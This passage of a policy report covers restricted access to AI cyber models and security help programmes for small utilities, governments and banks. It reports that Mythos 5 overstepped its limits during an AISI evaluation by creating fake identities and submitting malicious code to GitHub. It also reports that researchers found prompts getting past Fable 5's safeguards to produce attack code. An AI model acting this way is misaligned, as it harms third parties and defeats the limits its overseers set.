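There is less evidence of misuse by approved users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and it was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another without permission. This is mildly reassuring, since a model this good at hacking should attract criminals. However, the report covers only selected cases that Anthropic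 detected, and few people had access to Mythos during most of that period.

Anthropic's ability to detect misuse depends on what it can see. Its verification programme normally requires it to store customers' data, but some organisations are exempt. For customers with strict confidentiality needs, Anthropic is developing a system that combines automated monitoring with zero data retention, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). OpenAI's April expansion had a similar restriction. OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might not be available where it could see little about the user or their purpose.

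A more worrying incident involved no malicious user. In July 2026, while the UK's AISI was evaluating Mythos 5, the model created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

AISI employs specialists in testing AI models, and its identity and purpose were not in doubt. Vetting can keep criminals from using the model, but it can't stop the model from exceeding an honest user's instructions. Preventing that requires a better-behaved model or firm limits on what the model can access. Anthropic's limits on outgoing network traffic may help, but they apply only to the upper two tiers. A small organisation with Defense Access would have to think of such limits itself.

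### The June suspension

Approved users can also lose access through no fault of their own. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, a US government directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the country from using either model, including Anthropic's own employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. An identity check designed to keep out criminals may not record citizenship, and a company with an approved account may employ people of many nationalities.

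The cause was a report on the public model, Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that all the models it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

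The government had reason to be cautious. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's full hacking ability. The government could not immediately know whether the Amazon technique was a minor gap or the first sign of a larger one.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine programming. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, had to wait for further talks between Anthropic and the government.

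The interruption frustrated customers across the cybersecurity and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the harm, but a defender that had reorganised its work around Mythos 5 could lose the tool late on a Friday afternoon, with no violation to correct and nobody to appeal to. Large companies can keep a second provider and experienced staff in reserve. A small organisation that had used the model in place of a security specialist would have been much worse off.

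### Who chooses which defenders get access

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* raises the main objection to these programmes, which is that two companies decide which security firms get access to the best models. Those firms used to compete through talent, data and infrastructure, but they now need that access too. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Both companies also profit from selective access, because they can sell a dangerous capability while restricting it.

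The early lists of participants support the complaint. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up, eight of them banks or investment firms. Five of the 17, including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, were also launch partners in Glasswing. OpenAI replies that capabilities "should reach defenders broadly", with greater access for those who earn more trust. It says it uses objective criteria so that legitimate defenders of any size can qualify, and it has given some credits to teams that help others.

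Anthropic had a practical reason to start with large software makers. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every small business that installs the update benefits without needing access to Mythos. For a town with no security staff, that may help more than having its own access. But these repairs don't fix mistakes in how an organisation has set up its systems, such as a water utility connecting its pump controls to the internet with the password "1234".

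The October rules answer part of the objection, since individuals can apply, the requirements are public, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. But Anthropic still has wide discretion. Under an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, it may refuse organisations whose governments could force them to hand over access, or that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Such risks may be real, but a highly competent hospital could still be refused because of the country it is in.

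Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from government and business, might eventually be better suited to this work. Such a body could hear appeals and would not gain from admitting a paying customer. As of early December, Anthropic and OpenAI still controlled admission to their own programmes, and the US government helped review applications only for Anthropic's highest tier.

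## AI security help for local governments, utilities and small banks

A water utility with twelve employees can qualify for a restricted AI model by proving its identity and describing its security work, but it may have nobody who can act on what the model finds. In 2026 AI companies, security firms and the White House started programmes that send people as well as software. By the end of August, at least 12 states were responding to suspected Iranian cyberattacks on water systems. In some attacks, intruders disrupted programmable logic controllers (the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves) that the utilities had left reachable from the internet.

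A programme can do security work for an organisation or teach its staff to do it. Suppose a utility's pump controls are connected to the open internet. An engineer from a security firm could disconnect them in an afternoon, but if a supplier later reconnects them to make remote repairs easier, staff who only watched the engineer may not notice. Teaching an operator to find exposed equipment takes longer, but the operator can then repeat the check after every change. If the operator leaves, the utility loses that knowledge unless it has written the procedure down.

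### Anthropic's credits and weekly training

By June 2026 Anthropic had launched a $15 million programme for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. According to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*, the money comes as credits for using the company's models. Smaller governments can each apply for up to $100,000 in credits. Anthropic said it might add places for large local bodies, including the special districts that run ports, power, water and transit.

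The members do the security work themselves. They join a cohort with technology leaders from other governments, and Anthropic's technical staff give them weekly training and support. They also get runbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for defensive tasks, and templates that guide Claude through common jobs. This is mostly teaching, and a runbook can help even after a trained employee leaves. The first cohort began on the day of the announcement, and others were to follow through the summer. StateScoop does not report how long each cohort lasts, whether members must show that they have fixed anything, or whether Anthropic will publish results.

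As evidence that the approach works, Anthropic cites one state's security team, which used Anthropic's products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours. This count doesn't show how many were serious or how many the state fixed. It also comes from a government that already has a security team. The first two members Anthropic named were California and Texas, the two most populous states.

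The programme is also small compared with the need. The cohort is limited to 100 members, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026), while Texas alone has more than 7,400 public water systems. If each member received $100,000, they would use $10 million of the credits.

### Public models or Mythos?

StateScoop reports that the credits cover publicly available products, including Claude Opus 4.8, the scanning service Claude Security and the programming tool Claude Code. The GovTech headline implies that governments would receive the restricted Mythos model. StateScoop is almost certainly right, because it names the products and relays Anthropic's statement that the programme is separate from Project Glasswing, which was then the way to get access to Mythos.

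The public models are still useful for ordinary defence. Anthropic tells customers they need no special verification to review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts. A town doesn't need a model that can write exploits to find out which of its servers lack last month's updates.

The distinction became less sharp on 21 August, when Claude Security began running scans on Mythos 5 for customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Anthropic bills these scans as ordinary use, so a government on that plan could probably spend its credits on a Mythos scan, though not on using the model directly.

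### OpenAI's pilot with the Center for Internet Security

OpenAI works through the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that local governments already know. The center publishes widely used security standards and runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a network through which state and local governments exchange warnings about attacks and get help responding to them.

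On 3 September the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot in which governments and operators of critical infrastructure will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses, check that they are real, decide which to fix first and get help with repairs. Participants are to follow the Center's existing security standards, which give a small office an established list of priorities so that it does not have to invent one with a chatbot.

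The Center wants participants of different sizes, from different regions and with different levels of security experience. This could make the pilot more informative than one that recruits only capable volunteers, because it might show where a tool that suits a state agency is too hard for a village clerk to use. The Center has promised implementation guidance, lessons learned and recommendations for other public bodies. Its announcement doesn't give the pilot's length or the number of participants. It also doesn't commit the Center to publishing figures, such as how many confirmed flaws each participant repaired. Without such figures, the guidance would be hard to evaluate.

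### Engineers and training for 500 utilities

A scheme that began in October focuses more on installation. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) describes the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, which three organisations set up to help as many as 500 utilities. Any US water, wastewater, electricity or gas utility with annual revenue below $100 million can take part, which the founders say covers 97% of utilities.

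Each founder has a separate job:

- Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial equipment, provides tools that list the devices on a utility's network and suggest ways to deal with their weaknesses.
- Accenture, a consulting and technology company, installs and configures the tools, then continues to support the utility as it fits them into its operations.
- The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, teaches the utility's employees.

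Greig reports that James Lyne, chief executive of the SANS Institute, argues that even excellent security technology can't protect a utility whose employees don't know how to use it. Lyne has an interest in this view because he sells training, but the Afghan air force, which depended on contractors to keep its aircraft flying, had the same problem in an extreme form. The foundation has set no time limit on its help, so a utility doesn't have to learn everything before a deadline. Members can also ask one another what has worked.

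The $10 million comes to $20,000 for each of 500 utilities. That wouldn't pay a full-time engineer for long, and each utility still needs an employee with the authority to act on the warnings they read. Greig mentions no requirement to appoint one and no plan to publish an evaluation, although the founders may expand the scheme if it succeeds. The package consists of conventional security tools, not a general-purpose AI model, so we will learn more from it about how to deliver help than about whether utilities can supervise AI agents.

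The National Rural Water Association started another scheme after attacks on water utilities in July. Five companies that monitor customers' networks and respond to intrusions agreed to share information about threats and patches. A utility that pays for such a service has skilled people watching its systems at night, which a staff of twelve could not do however well trained they were.

### The White House pilots in Texas and South Carolina

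The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director launched Project Watershed 250 in Texas on 31 August. The project connects water utilities with security companies that help them for free for six months. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) names 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Dragos. Texas Cyber Command, the state's cybersecurity agency, oversees the work. The federal agencies CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency are partners.

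Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026) promises utilities a full security assessment and "hands-on remediation support", in which outside experts help make the repairs. This emphasis on repairs makes sense during a wave of attacks, because a course that ends in February would come too late for a utility whose controllers are exposed in September.

Texas has 7,400 public water systems and more than 3,000 wastewater plants. Even if each of the 13 companies could finish work on a different water system every week for 26 weeks, they would reach only 338, fewer than 5% of the public water systems. The state also wants to map the weaknesses that utilities share, which could help the other 95% if it leads to plain advice or to repairs by equipment makers.

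The second pilot, Project Lifeline 250, began in South Carolina on 26 October and also lasts six months. Its organisers picked a hospital in Newberry, according to Greenville Business Magazine's *Newberry Hospital Chosen for Free Federal Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2026). Under the plan quoted in Starks's *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (2026), companies will defend hospital networks, provide backup devices so that a hospital can continue critical care after an attack, and identify and replace risky old devices.

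A replaced device will still be safer after the companies leave, at least until it too becomes outdated, but network monitoring will stop unless the hospital pays for it or its own staff take over. Starks reports that the White House has not said what will happen when the six months end.

Both pilots are also meant to inform work elsewhere. Muoio (2026), in *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program*, reports that the national cyber director said lessons from Texas would guide expansion to other states, and that the South Carolina project will evaluate tools for use across the country. Geller (2026), in *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*, describes the South Carolina project as a possible source of lessons for healthcare nationwide. The federal health department jointly leads that project.

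Learning well from the pilots would require measurements before the companies arrive, when they leave and some months later. Counting a utility's internet-exposed controllers each time would show whether it had learned to keep its equipment offline or whether the equipment had only been disconnected once. Texas is also well placed to choose among volunteers by lottery, because it has many more utilities than the companies can serve. Neither pilot has announced such a design.

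| Programme | Who does the work | How long help lasts | What recipients do | Plans for results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, state and local governments | Members' staff, with weekly training | Not stated; new cohorts through summer 2026 | Apply, then find and fix their own flaws | None reported |
| Center for Internet Security and OpenAI | Participants' staff, with support | Not stated | Test AI on real security tasks, following the Center's standards | Guidance and lessons learned |
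| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | Accenture installs; the utility's staff train and respond | No time limit | Have revenue below $100 million | None reported, but success may bring expansion |
| Project Watershed 250, Texas | Security companies, with the utilities | Six months, to the end of February 2027 | Volunteer and open their systems to assessment | Lessons for other states |
| Project Lifeline 250, South Carolina | Security companies, with the hospitals | Six months, to late April 2027 | Take part in the defence and replacement work | Evaluation of tools for national use |

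### One patch after another

Scanning tools find flaws much faster than a small office can repair them. In Quinlan (2026), *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery*, Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security says about 4,274 new software vulnerabilities were disclosed in October 2025 and 17,060 in October 2026. Rose thinks the number grew because more people are looking for flaws with better AI tools, not because software suddenly got worse.

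Most of the flaws that concern state and local governments are in commercial and open-source products, not in programs they wrote. A county therefore has to track, test and install each patch, but it doesn't have to find the flaws or write the fixes. Suppose 1% of the disclosures affect software that a county uses, and its only technician spends half an hour on each. The technician would need about 21 hours for the flaws from October 2025 and about 85 hours, half a working month, for those from October 2026. If a new scanner finds another 40 problems in the county's own website, the technician will fall further behind.

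Rose also estimates that attackers could not practically exploit about 90% of disclosed vulnerabilities. In this example, that leaves about 17 dangerous flaws out of 171, which the technician could deal with in about nine hours if somebody could reliably pick them out. Help with sorting flaws, one of the tasks in the OpenAI pilot, may therefore be more useful to a small office than help with finding them. But if the AI wrongly marks a flaw as harmless, a technician with no time to check it will leave it unfixed.

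Patching also interrupts services. Experts at the Center told governments to expect more maintenance downtime and to treat outages as a "new normal". A county office can restart its email server at midnight, but a water utility has to keep the pumps running while it updates the computer that controls them. A utility that has a list of vulnerabilities still needs people to plan the work, run the equipment by hand if necessary and reverse the update if it fails.

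For this reason, Rose recommends getting the basics right and says a relatively small set of controls can remove a significant amount of risk even when many vulnerabilities exist. A utility that takes its pump controls off the internet makes many of their flaws much harder for attackers to reach, including flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Staff can learn to do this without learning to read code.

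### Repairs at the source

Money spent on widely used software can spare small organisations some of this work. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, offers $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help maintainers of open-source projects. TNW (2026) wrote that the fund targets the real bottleneck, patching, which had not kept pace with the flaws that Glasswing's models found.

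The fund aims to patch existing flaws in popular projects, automate scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy, and make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. The third aim would help small organisations most, because software that rules out a common type of mistake eventually needs fewer updates, while faster patching gives the county technician more of them to install.

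Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants to learn what works, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* also reports. It promised details of the first recipients within weeks, but did not say how long grants would last or how it would measure success. Recipients will make the repairs with the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Credits can pay for an AI model to draft patches, but not for the time volunteers spend reviewing them.

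Other funding is in cash. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations. In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from seven AI and software companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. AWS, which contributed $2.5 million, said the money would provide tools, automation and training so that projects could keep pace with the vulnerability reports that AI models generate. The companies' own products helped to create this workload.

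GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes a programme that gives projects weekly training in secure coding, AI security and handling vulnerabilities. Each project receives $6,000 during the course and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, six and twelve months in, and can consult GitHub's security staff throughout the year. Holding back 40% of the money gives maintainers a reason to return, and the check-ins let GitHub see whether they still use what they learned. The programmes for governments and utilities could copy this at little cost, although a town that is short of staff may find even two check-ins a burden.

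### What large banks told small ones

A few large US banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America, got early access to Mythos. They shared information about what they found with smaller banks that had no access, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Slash Patch Times as Anthropic’s Mythos Exposes Security Gaps*, which relays a Reuters report from May 2026. The model found several hundred to several thousand vulnerabilities of low to moderate severity in banks' systems. In response, banks began installing patches in days instead of weeks and replacing technology that its makers would soon stop supporting.

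One lesson was that Mythos can combine several lower-risk weaknesses into a high-risk one. For example, a small bank's website might reveal employees' usernames, its login page might allow unlimited password attempts, and an old server might let any employee open customer files. Each fault might get a low or moderate rating, but together they would let a stranger reach the files. A small bank can apply this lesson without using Mythos itself.

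This lesson also means that Rose's 90% estimate may be too reassuring. If it treats each vulnerability separately, some of the flaws that look harmless could still form part of a chain. A technician who safely ignored them in 2025 may have to reconsider them, which would add to the nine hours of urgent work in the county example.

Sharing helps most when banks use the same commercial software. A flaw in a large bank's own trading program is irrelevant to a bank with three branches. Small banks also rely more on outside suppliers, and often have to wait for them to fix a flawed product. ProSight's *A Call to Action With Mythos in View* reports that some community bank leaders planned to let industry groups and big banks act as "canaries in the coal mine", finding the problems and working out how to manage them.

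That is a reasonable way to divide the work of finding flaws, since a hundred small banks don't each need to find the same one. It works less well for the work that comes after a flaw is found. Lynne Johnston of the consulting firm Huron told ProSight that banks of every size should use the announcement to re-examine their own defences. Johnston recommends stronger access controls, automatic patching and dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely through them. Although a large bank can explain why those measures matter, it can't decide which of a small bank's employees should be able to open customer files.

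The evidence for the sharing comes from unnamed sources, and PYMNTS gives no separate patching times for small banks. It also doesn't mention any duty to act on a warning, whereas US nuclear operators must follow their industry body's most important recommendations. It is therefore unclear how many small banks fixed anything because of the warnings.

### The loss of federal funding

Private help is arriving as federal help shrinks. StateScoop reports that state and local governments are struggling to close gaps left when the Trump administration cancelled funding and programmes, including the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program and support for MS-ISAC. The Center for Internet Security still runs the MS-ISAC network and is using its members' experience to shape the OpenAI pilot. StateScoop doesn't quantify the services or staff that governments lost, so its report doesn't show how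 much of the gap the new programmes fill.

Anthropic's credits are unlikely to replace the lost money fully, because they buy only Anthropic's services, while cash can buy whatever an organisation lacks most, such as a new firewall or a technician's time. A state with its own security team can make good use of the credits, but a county that has to let its only technician go could receive $100,000 in credits and have nobody left to install patches.
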